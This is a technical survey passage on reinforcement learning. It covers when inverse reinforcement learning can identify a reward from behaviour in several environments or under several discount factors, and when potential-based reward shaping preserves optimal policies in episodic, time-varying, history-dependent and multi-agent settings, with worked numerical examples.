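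In a single environment, the agent's policy leaves a reward on states and actions with one free dimension for each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this freedom exactly. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Then exactly one reward has π as its maximum causal entropy policy and v as its value function (including the entropy bonus):

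R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The policy therefore places no restriction on v. An agent may choose an action often because its immediate reward is high or because it leads to states with high value, and more data from the same environment can't distinguish these explanations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions in tasks with a fixed number of steps. It adds that rewards for situations the demonstrator never reaches are also undetermined.

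### The condition for two environments

Suppose the agent has the same reward and discount factor under dynamics T₁ and T₂. Write TΦ for the average potential of the next state, so that (TΦ)(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′). Adding F to the reward leaves the agent's behaviour in the first environment unchanged exactly when F = γT₁Φ₁ − Φ₁ for some potential Φ₁. In the second environment the condition is F = γT₂Φ₂ − Φ₂, where Φ₂ may be a different potential. An observer of both environments therefore can't detect F exactly when

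Φ₁(s) − γ(T₁Φ₁)(s, a) = Φ₂(s) − γ(T₂Φ₂)(s, a) for every s and a.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes the ambiguity as two potentials that produce the same shaped reward in their respective environments.

This is a linear system with |S||A| equations and 2|S| unknowns. Giving every state the same potential in both environments always solves it, and corresponds to adding a constant to the reward. The observer can determine the reward up to a constant exactly when there are no other solutions, i.e. when the system's rank (its number of independent equations) is 2|S| − 1. In general, 2|S| minus the rank is the number of free dimensions left in the reward.

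Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is determined up to a constant if the system has only constant solutions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this condition into the rank test and proved that it is also necessary. Both results also hold for agents with different discount factors.

### Three lakes

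A boat is always at either the west or the east shore of a lake. At each step, its pilot steers east or west. The table gives the probability that the boat ends the step at the east shore, which is the same whichever shore it starts from.

| | Steering east | Steering west |
|---|---|---|
| Lake A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lake B | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Lake C | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose an observer watches the same pilot on two of these lakes. Let x₁ and x₂ be the east shore's potential minus the west shore's on the first and second lake. On each lake, an action leads to the same average potential from either shore, so subtracting the west-shore equation from the east-shore equation gives x₁ = x₂. Subtracting the equations for the two actions at one shore gives g₁x₁ = g₂x₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the differences between the two probabilities on the first and second lake.

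Lakes A and B both have g = 0.4, so the second equation repeats the first and x₁ can be any number. The rank is 2, one less than the 3 required. On lakes A and C, the second equation is 0.4x₁ = 0.8x₂. Together with x₁ = x₂, it forces both differences to be zero, so the rank is 3 and the observer can determine the reward up to a constant.

Lake B could be lake A with a steady wind. The wind makes the boat more likely to end up in the east, but steering affects where the boat ends up as much as before, so the observer learns nothing new about the reward.

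To see what the observer misses, let γ = 0.9 and give the west shore a potential of 0 and the east shore a potential of 10. On lake A, this adds the following rewards:

| Starting shore | Steering east | Steering west |
|---|---|---|
| West | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| East | −4.6 | −8.2 |

On lake B, the same potential would add 1.8 more on every step than the rewards in the table do. Because this difference is constant, the rewards in the table don't affect behaviour there either. On lake C, however, they favour steering west over steering east by 3.6, so an observer who learned the reward on lakes A and B could steer the wrong way on lake C.

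### Patient and impatient agents

An observer can also keep the dynamics the same and compare agents with different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. Rolland and colleagues show that this comparison determines the reward up to a constant exactly when every non-constant function of the next state has an average that depends on the action in at least one state.

Suppose the condition holds and F is undetectable with both discount factors. Comparing the equations for different actions shows that γ₁Φ₁ − γ₂Φ₂ has the same average for every action, so it must be constant. From the rest of the equation, it follows that Φ₁ − Φ₂ is constant too. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, both potentials must be constant. Lake A meets the condition, so watching a patient pilot and an impatient one there is enough, even though watching a single pilot on lakes A and B is not.

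Cao and colleagues proved that the same condition lets an observer identify a reward from a single agent in a single environment if the reward is known to depend only on the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an equivalent condition and stresses that it concerns the dynamics, not the amount of data.

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of a second discount factor in a random environment with ten states and five actions. They started with the exact policy of one agent with γ = 0.95 and ran a search for a matching reward from six random starting points. The rewards they found reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy of an agent with γ = 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

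They didn't check their own condition in this experiment. The rank test makes that check easy. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The test also succeeded on a grid of 100 cells, where the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other.

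### What the agent can't influence

Random environments are an easy case, because the rank is too low only when the two dynamics are related in a special way. Realistic environments often have such structure. Many include an exogenous variable, such as the weather or a market price, which changes regardless of what the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove that when such a variable is present, no number of environments can determine the reward up to a constant. For example, a bonus for sunny days adds the same expected total to every policy, so it never affects the agent's behaviour.

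For the same reason, failing to detect this bonus is harmless as long as the agent still cannot control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a test for a more modest goal, that every reward consistent with the agent's behaviour in two environments produces the correct policy in a third. This holds exactly when observing the agent in the third environment would not remove any more freedom, which means that adding its equations raises the rank by |S|. Lakes A and B pass this test for any third lake where g is again 0.4, but fail it for lake C.

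One of their experiments used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. The model had 400 states, and the two environments differed in how strongly productivity fluctuated. The rank was 552 instead of the required 799, which left 248 dimensions of the reward free. Even so, the pair passed the test for a third environment where productivity fluctuated 15 times as strongly as in the more volatile of the two. In another experiment, on a grid with changing wind, watching more than four agents added no information. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it produced the correct policy under a new distribution of wind directions.

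Knowing something about the reward in advance can replace some of the missing information. In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and investment. By restricting the reward to weighted sums of these quantities, Rolland and colleagues could recover it exactly, including the constant. For rewards that vary over time, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly assumes that the reward rarely changes or that it combines only a few features.

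The rank test is unreliable when the observer has only estimates of the dynamics. If the observer mistook the 0.8 on lake B for 0.81, the rank for lakes A and B would rise from 2 to 3, and the reward would wrongly appear identifiable. Rolland and colleagues therefore calculate the system's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the system is to losing another independent equation. If this value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each action's transition matrix, the true system must have the required rank. With two actions, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.018.

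### When the reward depends on the next state

In the environment with ten states and four actions, a reward on full transitions has 400 entries, and watching a maximum causal entropy agent leaves 370 dimensions of the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing this ambiguity with data from several environments. Their result for a single environment also shows how much ambiguity would remain after watching the agent in all of them.

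By that result, an observer cannot detect an added reward F in an environment exactly when F is trivial there. Only potential shaping is trivial under every T, so an observer who watches the agent under all dynamics can determine the reward up to potential shaping, which has 10 dimensions. If the observer doesn't know β, the reward's positive scale also remains undetermined.

All of this assumes a single discount factor. If the observer also watches agents with a second discount factor, F must be potential shaping under both factors and is therefore constant.

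The observer doesn't need every possible environment to get this far. Each environment determines at most 30 numbers, and the observer needs 390, so at least 13 environments are necessary. A short unpublished construction, which readers can check for themselves, shows that 19 are enough if the observer knows the policy in every state. Arrange the ten states in a circle and use these environments:

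- one in which every action leaves the agent where it is;
- nine in which the first action leaves the agent where it is and every other action moves it j places around the circle, for j from 1 to 9;
- nine more in which the second action leaves the agent where it is and every other action moves it j places.

If F is trivial in all 19 environments, the argument from the shorter proof of the 1999 theorem applies. The first environment determines each state's potential. In the others, we compare staying in a state with moving to another and staying there. Every action leads from every state to every other state in at least one of these environments, so F is potential shaping on every step.

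In general, the construction uses 2|S| − 1 environments. With only two actions, no smaller set can work, because the observer needs 2|S|² − |S| numbers and each environment determines at most |S|.

### Learning from an optimal agent

An optimal agent reveals only which actions are best. Amin and Singh asked what an experimenter could still learn from such an agent by choosing the dynamics. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state and isn't constant. (Any behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, so no experiment could rule one out.)

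If the experimenter can choose any dynamics, the method has two stages. The first finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent stay or move to the other state in its pair. The agent settles in the better one, so each experiment halves the candidates for the best state. With 100 states, seven experiments find the best state and seven more find the worst.

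The second stage measures the other states on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In each state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability q and to the worst otherwise. It stays if the state's reward is above q and gambles if it is below. The experimenter adjusts q separately for each state between experiments, halving the range of possible rewards each time. Seven more experiments narrow every range to less than 0.01, bringing the total to 21. An added constant and a positive scale factor remain unknown.

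Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also tested a case where they could only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze. The reward was 10 in one cell, 1 in five others and 0 in the rest. For each new experiment, a greedy algorithm considered ten random mazes and chose the one expected to rule out the most candidate rewards in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best maze and settings they tried.

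*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the choice of environment can matter by comparing two gridworlds with the same kinds of cells in different layouts. A reward taught in the first also works in the second, but teaching only in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

We can't use gambles between states to measure a reward that belongs to an action. In the earlier example with two states, where action a has reward 1 in state 1, b is never optimal there under any dynamics if its reward is less than 0.1. An observer who watched an optimal agent under every possible T would never learn whether b's reward was 0.05 or −1,000.

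The table shows what remains unknown after watching an agent under every possible T with one discount factor:

| Reward depends on | Maximum causal entropy agent, β known | Optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| State only | a constant | a constant and positive scaling |
| State and action | a constant | a constant, positive scaling and some rewards of rejected actions |
| State, action and next state | potential shaping | potential shaping, positive scaling and further changes |

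A maximum causal entropy agent's choices do reveal the reward for b. Suppose β = 1 and both actions lead to the same next state. The agent then chooses a about 2.7 times as often as b if the reward for b is 0, 2.6 times as often if it is 0.05, and 55 times as often if it is −3. An optimal agent would choose a every time in all three cases.

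## Does the result hold when episodes end, or when shaping depends on time, actions or history?

The proofs so far assumed a discount factor below 1 and rewards that continue forever. Many tasks instead consist of episodes that end, such as games or attempts at a maze. Potential shaping still preserves optimal policies in these tasks if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.

### Tasks without discounting

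Ng and colleagues also stated their theorem for γ = 1. Undiscounted rewards can sum to infinity, so they assumed that the environment has an absorbing state with no further rewards and that every policy eventually reaches it. Under these conditions, the safe shaping terms are exactly those of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding a constant bonus to every step preserves optimal policies in a discounted task that never ends, but it can change them in an undiscounted task that ends. Suppose one route to the end takes one step and earns 5, while another takes two steps and earns 4 in total. A bonus of 2 per step raises these totals to 7 and 8, so the longer route becomes optimal. This bonus can't be a difference of potentials, because that difference is Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 on any step that leaves the agent where it is.

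With discounting, a designer can fix the bonus by setting its potential, which is usually −k/(1 − γ), to zero at the end of the episode. The agent then receives k/(1 − γ) instead of k on the last step. With γ = 0.9 and k = 1, it receives 1 for every ordinary step and 10 for the last one, and the discounted total is 10 however long the episode lasts. The larger final bonus makes up for the bonuses the agent gives up by stopping. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so this fix doesn't work without discounting.

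### The potential at the end of an episode

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that potential shaping can change the optimal policy when an episode ends at a state with non-zero potential. If the episode ends at s_N after N steps, the telescoping sum leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which would shrink to zero if the episode never ended. The agent's actions can change the size of this term because they affect where and when the episode ends.

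His example has two exits, each one step away from a state with potential 0. The table uses γ = 0.9.

| Exit | Original reward | Potential of the exit | Shaped reward | Shaped reward if both exits have potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

The agent should choose g₂, but the shaped reward makes g₁ much better. With these potentials, shaping changes the optimal choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

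This doesn't contradict the discounted theorem, which assumes that rewards continue after the agent reaches an exit. An agent that stayed at g₁ forever would receive a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −100 on every later step. Discounted to the start, these penalties total −900, which cancels the gain. If the episode stops at g₁, the agent keeps the gain of 900 because it avoids the penalties.

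Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this can also change the optimal policy. Suppose each exit is reached through a corridor, and the two corridors have potentials of 1,000 and 10. Entering the first gives a shaping reward of 900, and entering the second gives 9. With no shaping reward on the final step, nothing cancels these rewards, so the first route is worth 900 and the second 9 + 0.9 × 100 = 99. If the exits have potential zero, the final step subtracts the corridor's potential, and the routes are worth 0 and 90, as they are without shaping.

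When γ = 1 and every episode must end, the terminal states may share any constant potential C, because it adds the same amount to every episode. Grześ derives this from a linear program whose variables are how often the agent takes each action. With discounting, a shared constant can change the best policy, because it adds γᴺC to an episode that ends at step N. A positive C therefore favours stopping early, and a negative C favours stopping late.

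When a time limit ends the episode, the state the agent has reached becomes terminal, so its potential must be zero for that visit. The same state can keep its usual potential at other times. If the final potential isn't set to zero, then with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, a difference of 10 between the potentials of two final states changes the difference between their returns by about 3.7. If the task continues and the limit only interrupts data collection, a learner that adds its own estimate of the remaining shaped value should keep the usual potential, because that estimate is already lower by Φ(s_N), which cancels the potential added at the last step.

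Some planning methods look only a fixed number of steps ahead and deliberately use a non-zero final potential as a rough estimate of later rewards. This potential can change the chosen action, but Grześ cites a result by Eck and colleagues that the effect disappears as the planning horizon approaches infinity.

R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, also has endings of this kind. It explores by assuming that states it hasn't tried often enough have the highest possible value, so its planned paths stop at these unknown states. Grześ shows that only the potentials of unknown states affect its exploration. An earlier analysis required the potential to be at least V\* everywhere to keep the algorithm optimistic. Grześ found an algebraic error in that analysis and proved that a non-negative potential in unknown states is enough, as long as known terminal states have potential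 zero.

### Potentials that change over time

The converse of the 1999 theorem assumes that the designer fixes F(s, a, s′) in advance without knowing T or R, and that the agent receives F on every step and maximizes the shaped return. Later methods drop one or more of these assumptions.

Devlin and Kudenko, in 2012, dropped the assumption that F stays the same over time. Their shaping term is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

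where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The sum still telescopes, so the policy ordering stays the same. Bahrpeyma adds the conditions that the potentials stay bounded in tasks that never end, and that the potential at the end of an episode doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

When the agent leaves a state, the designer must subtract the same potential they added when the agent arrived. In the small example with γ = 0.9, an agent that enters m when m's potential is 10 receives 9. Suppose the designer lowers this potential to 4 while the agent is there. The designer must still subtract 10 when the agent leaves. If they subtract only 4, the agent gains a discounted total of 9 − 0.9 × 4 = 5.4 from the detour.

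This mistake is easy to make with a replay buffer, which stores past steps so that a learner can train on them again. Bahrpeyma warns against updating the next state's potential in a stored step while keeping the current state's old potential. Recomputing both with the latest potential gives ordinary potential shaping, but the reward function then changes slightly after every update. The theorem doesn't cover whether training will remain stable.

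The short proof of the converse extends to this case if the original reward may also vary with time. Let −Φ(s, t) be the total shaping reward for staying in s from time t onward. Comparing this with the total for moving to s′ and staying there gives F = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t). So allowing F to vary with time adds only time-varying potentials to the safe family. This extension is unpublished, so readers may want to check it.

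### Advice about actions

A designer may want to recommend an action without giving a potential to the state it leads to. In another 2003 paper, Wiewiora and colleagues let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so the shaping term becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain why the agent must choose actions differently under this shaping.

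The shaping rewards now telescope to −Φ(s, a), so different actions in the same state can lose different amounts. To correct for this, the agent has to choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q′ is the value it learns from the shaped rewards. In the small example, the direct route is worth 5 and the detour 4.5. If the direct route has a potential of 2 and the detour 0, the learned values are 3 and 4.5. An agent that used only these values would take the detour, even though the designer meant to recommend the direct route. Adding the potentials back restores 5 and 4.5. This method therefore does not assume that the agent maximizes the shaped return.

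In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to turn any advice into a shaping reward that preserves optimal policies. An expert gives a reward for each recommended action. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a potential Φ(s, a), using the negative of the expert's reward as the reward for learning Φ. They claimed that if Φ starts at zero, the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions.

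Behboudian and colleagues found the flaw. The correction at time t is the current potential Φₜ(s, a), not the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), so starting Φ at zero removes the correction only for the first step. Also, once Φ has settled, the update rule makes the average of γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equal to the expert's reward, so the agent in effect maximizes the task reward plus the advice. The 1999 converse rules out a general guarantee that adding such a reward preserves optimal policies.

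An experiment tested this on a 2-by-2 grid with γ = 0.3. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and bad expert advice added a reward of 1 for moving away from it. An agent next to the goal could get a discounted return of 1 by finishing, or at least 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10 by repeatedly stepping away and coming back. In 50 runs, the 2015 method failed to converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration didn't help. The corrected rule, which added Φₜ, converged to the optimal policy.

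However, with the correction, good advice slowed learning. Rewarding good actions pushes their potentials below zero, and they keep falling during training. The agent has learned its values from rewards that used earlier, less negative potentials, so adding the latest potential lowers the values of the recommended actions too much.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which learns the task values from the original reward alone. It keeps separate estimates of the value of following the advice and adds them only when choosing actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training. This drops the assumption that shaping continues forever. The agent found the optimal policy despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. However, the researchers tuned how quickly the weight fell for each kind of advice, so a designer who doesn't know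 how good the advice is would have to guess the rate. In the small grid, the weight reached zero after about 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice.

### Bonuses that depend on the past

Intrinsic motivation rewards an agent for exploring, for example by giving it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus for the same step can shrink each time the agent repeats it, so it depends on the agent's history as well as its current state. Such bonuses can badly misdirect an agent. If it is rewarded for seeing things it can't predict, it may spend all its time watching a television that changes channels at random.

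Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, turn these bonuses into a potential-based form. The agent receives each bonus, but the method subtracts all of them on the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. For a bonus of 1 received n steps before the end, it subtracts 1/γⁿ, so the bonus's discounted total is zero. The potential is the accumulated amount to be subtracted, which changes from Φₜ to (Φₜ + Fₜ)/γ when the agent receives a bonus of Fₜ. A bonus must not depend on later actions, since the agent could then change a potential that was already set. The task must also end, or the bonuses would never be subtracted. In two simple environments, the method kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy.

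Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues generalize this in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) by letting the designer choose when a later penalty cancels each bonus. They prove that their method, generalized reward matching, covers all potential-based shaping. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a delay of one step, a bonus of 9 for entering m is followed by a penalty of 10 on the next step, which is the shaping reward from the small example. Both methods let F depend on more than the current state, action and next state.

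In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object to cancelling the whole bonus at the end of an episode when the bonus measures the value of information, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next episode. They treat the whole learning process as one decision problem, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), whose state contains the agent's current situation and everything it has observed so far. A policy in this problem is a learning algorithm, and the best one explores optimally for a given range of possible environments.

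In this larger problem, the safe shaping terms are γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁), where hₜ is the history up to time t. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this form is sufficient and necessary to guarantee that the best learning algorithm under the shaped rewards is also the best under the original ones. So F may depend on the past, but the 1999 result still holds in full once the history is part of the state. Necessity is harder to prove than in the original result because rewards are part of the history, so changing the original reward also changes the states.

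An experiment tested this by training a learning algorithm on pairs of slot machines, one paying with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The algorithm had ten pulls to find and use the better machine. A potential equal to the number of times it had pulled whichever machine paid first helped it learn the optimal strategy sooner. When this number was used directly as a reward, the algorithm learned to stick with that machine even when it was the worse one.

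The guarantee for an ordinary policy is weaker. A potential based on the agent's training history may not return to zero at the end of each episode, so the term that Grześ identified remains. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if the potential is bounded and never decreases during training, the best policy under the shaped reward eventually comes within any chosen distance of the true optimum. The potential's influence fades because it can rise by a noticeable amount only finitely many times.

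For example, an agent might have to find the one lever out of 100 that gives a reward, with a potential equal to the number of different levers it has tried. Once it has tried them all, the potential stays at 100. In a task that never ends, this only shifts every reward by the same constant. But if episodes can have different lengths, it can still affect which policy is optimal. With γ = 0.9, stopping after one step leaves a discounted potential of 90, while stopping after two leaves 81. Subtracting 100 from the potential at every step would remove this difference once the agent had tried all the levers.

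### Using the task reward to correct a bonus

Potential shaping makes the total bonus independent of the agent's actions. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that this discards useful information. Their method, ADOPS, lets the total bonus depend on the actions but corrects any bonus that would change which actions are optimal.

In its ideal form, ADOPS has access to the optimal values under the task reward. Where necessary, it lowers the bonus for a suboptimal action just enough to keep that action suboptimal, and raises the bonus for an optimal action so that it stays optimal. In the small example, the direct route is worth 5 and the detour 4.5, so a bonus of 9 for entering m would make the detour better. ADOPS cuts that bonus to just under 0.5. It would leave a bonus of 0.4 unchanged, since the detour would still be worth only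 4.9.

This is the inequality test for optimality-preserving transformations, applied during training. The test uses the optimal values, which depend on both R and T, so it drops the assumption that the designer chooses F without knowing either. Forbes and colleagues prove that some safe shaping rewards are not potential-based, but their example doubles the task reward, which the 1999 theorem already allows.

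The practical version replaces the optimal values with estimates of the values under the agent's current policy. Its proof assumes that these estimates are exact and that training ends only at a "stable" policy, roughly one that changing the action in any single state would not clearly improve. The guarantee therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Early estimates are often poor, so another version, ADOPES, phases in the correction during training.

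Forbes and colleagues compared these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent that explores at random rarely earns any points. Their baseline was an agent with an uncorrected exploration bonus.

| Method | Runs | Result compared with the uncorrected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Repay at the end of the episode | 1 for each of two versions | never scored |
| Repay after one step | 10 for each of two versions | worse (p = 0.009 and 0.031) |
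| PIES, adapted to fade out the bonus | 20 | worse, but not significantly (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPES | 20 | better (p = 0.038) |

Cancelling the bonuses at the end of the episode failed because the final penalty has to grow with each step to offset discounting. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a penalty of about 4 × 10¹⁹ on the last. These penalties drove the agent to stand still. The PIES agent did well at first, but its score dropped as the bonus faded and never recovered. ADOPES did better, but the evidence for its advantage is modest because it comes from one game.

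Bahrpeyma's framework, from August 2026, separates methods like these by what they do to the task reward. Some add to it, some replace it, some redistribute it over time or relabel the goal, and others leave it unchanged and guide the learner another way. Potential-based guarantees apply directly only to methods that add a reward. The original PIES changes how the agent chooses actions, so its guarantee comes from the advice fading. When developers repeatedly retrain a reward model on human preferences and use it in place of a task reward, the shaping theorem gives no guarantee unless they can relate the two rewards in some other way.

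In this framework, a potential whose formula changes during training is also different from a fixed potential over a larger state. The value of a potential based on the agent's current beliefs may change at every step, but if the formula stays the same, this is ordinary potential shaping with the beliefs as part of the state. Bahrpeyma cautions that when a potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or stored data, a guarantee for the combined system of learner and environment doesn't automatically hold in the original environment.

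### Games with several players

In a stochastic game, several players act at once and each has its own reward function. A player's best policy depends on what the others do, so the question is whether shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

Lu and colleagues prove both directions of the theorem for such games. Each player i can have a different potential Φᵢ, as long as it is zero in terminal states. If the other players' policies are fixed, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies in that process, so the equilibria stay the same. In 2011, while Lu and colleagues' paper was under review, Devlin and Kudenko published a proof that potential shaping preserves equilibria.

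To prove the converse, Lu and colleagues use the three-state environment from the earlier proof and let only player 1's actions affect the next state. Player 1 then effectively faces a single-agent problem, so a shaping term for player 1 that is not potential-based can reverse its best choice. When that happens, the equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original. A guarantee that covers all games therefore still requires potential-based shaping, however many players there are.

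The theorem concerns the whole set of equilibria. A game can have several, and shaping may still influence which one the players learn.

Grześ shows that a non-zero potential at the end of an episode can also create a new equilibrium. In his two-step example, player 1 first chooses between a safe branch, where both players receive 9, and a risky one, where they receive 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. The original game has equilibria that lead to 10 and to 9, but none that leads to −10, because player 1 could switch to the safe branch. If the end state with the reward of −10 has a potential of M for both players, and every other potential is zero, then a mismatch is worth M − 10 without discounting. When M is above 20, that is more than the 10 for matching, so deliberately mismatching becomes an equilibrium.

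## What goes wrong when a learned reward is used under new dynamics?

Suppose an observer knows the dynamics T₁, has the right model of the expert, and can watch for as long as they like. If the expert is a maximum causal entropy agent, every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies correctly under T₁. Under new dynamics T₂, some of those rewards can rank the policies in exactly the reverse of the correct order.

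The cause is successor redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average reward. Behaviour under T₁ depends only on the averages under T₁. Under T₂ the outcomes have different probabilities, so the averages change by different amounts for different rewards.

### A slippery grid

Skalse and Abate give an example in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a square grid, and stepping off one edge brings it back at the opposite edge. Under T₁ the grid is slippery, so going right moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other actions slip in the same way. Under T₂ the grid is dry, and every action moves the agent in the chosen direction.

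Compare two rewards that depend only on the direction in which the agent actually moves:

| Actual movement | Plain reward | Diagonal reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | 3 | −3 |
| left | −3 | 3 |
| up-right or down-right | 0 | 3 |
| up-left or down-left | 0 | −3 |
| up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, choosing right earns an average of (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1 under the plain reward and (−3 + 3 + 3)/3 = 1 under the diagonal reward. The other actions agree too:

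| Action | Slippery grid, plain | Slippery grid, diagonal | Dry grid, plain | Dry grid, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| left | −1 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| up or down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An expert on the slippery grid therefore behaves identically under both rewards. On the dry grid, each reward is the negative of the other. If the expert's true reward is the plain one and the observer has learned the diagonal one, an agent trained with the learned reward on the dry grid will go left forever, which is the worst it could do under the true reward.

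### Any difference in dynamics is enough

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an action has different outcome probabilities under T₁ and T₂, redistribution under T₁ can give that action any average reward under T₂. The rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two linear equations, one that keeps the average under T₁ fixed and one that sets the average under T₂. The coefficients in each equation are the outcome probabilities, which sum to 1. Since the two sets of probabilities differ, neither is a multiple of the other, so the equations always have a solution.

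The two environments can be very similar. On the muddy road, where going ahead works with probability 0.8, adding 2,000 for each success and subtracting 8,000 for each failure leaves the average reward unchanged. If the probability falls to 0.79, the same adjustment lowers the average reward by 100.

Skalse and Abate formalise this in two theorems about transfer, which cover optimal experts, maximum causal entropy experts, and Boltzmann-rational experts, who choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ\*). If the dynamics T₂ differ from T₁ for at least one action in one state, then some pairs of rewards produce the same expert behaviour under T₁ but have different optimal policies under T₂. A method that relies on this behaviour therefore cannot guarantee an optimal policy under T₂.

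The second theorem uses a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when they order policies the same way, to 1, when they order them in opposite ways. Whatever the expert does under T₁, the rewards that fit its behaviour include pairs whose distance under T₂ is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. Such a pair can be built from an action whose outcome probabilities differ between T₁ and T₂. Adding a redistribution can give this action a very large average reward under T₂, and subtracting the same redistribution gives it a very large penalty. Both rewards fit the behaviour under T₁, but under T₂ the redistribution outweighs everything else in them.

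Changing the discount factor causes similar trouble through potential shaping. In the small example with a detour through m, a potential of 20 at m adds 18 when the agent enters and subtracts 20 when it leaves. With γ = 0.9, the 20 is discounted to 18, so the two cancel. If someone uses the learned reward with γ = 0.8, the 20 is discounted to 16 and the detour gains 2. The agent then values the detour at 6 instead of 4, and prefers it to going directly, which is worth 5. Skalse and Abate prove both theorems for this case too, provided the choice of action affects the next state somewhere.

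### What "worst case" means here

The theorems cover every reward that fits the expert's behaviour, but a learning algorithm returns only one, which may be a good one. Skalse and Abate suggest that if the true reward is probably simple or sparse, and the algorithm searches for rewards of that kind, it may be enough to consider only those. On the slippery grid, the plain reward is nonzero for two directions of movement and the diagonal reward for six, so an algorithm that favours sparse rewards would choose the plain one. That helps only if the true reward is sparse, which we can't confirm from the demonstrations.

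Limiting the size of rewards also helps. On the muddy road, the original rewards are 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for getting stuck, with an average of 7.8. If no reward may exceed 10, the most extreme redistribution that keeps this average gives 7.25 for reaching the goal and 10 for getting stuck. When the probability of success falls to 0.79, the average is 7.69 under the original rewards and 7.83 under the redistributed ones. The error is therefore at most 0.14, whereas without the limit it could be arbitrarily large.

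The distance also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Suppose one reward function assigns 0.001 to an action, another assigns −0.001, and both assign 0 to everything else. The distance between them is 1, even though optimizing the wrong one loses very little reward.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Redistribution is possible only if the reward depends on the next state. Many methods avoid it by learning a reward that depends only on the state and action, but potential shaping can still make that reward fail under new dynamics. A shaping term contains Φ(s′), so to write it as a function of s and a, the learner must replace s′ with the next state that T₁ produces.

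In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine give an undiscounted example. From a state S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. A learner could instead give 1 for choosing a in S, −1 for choosing b, and 0 for both returns, which is the true reward shaped with potentials of 1 at A and −1 at B. If the actions are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the learned reward still gives 1 for choosing a. An agent that maximizes it therefore keeps visiting B and receives a true reward of −1 each time.

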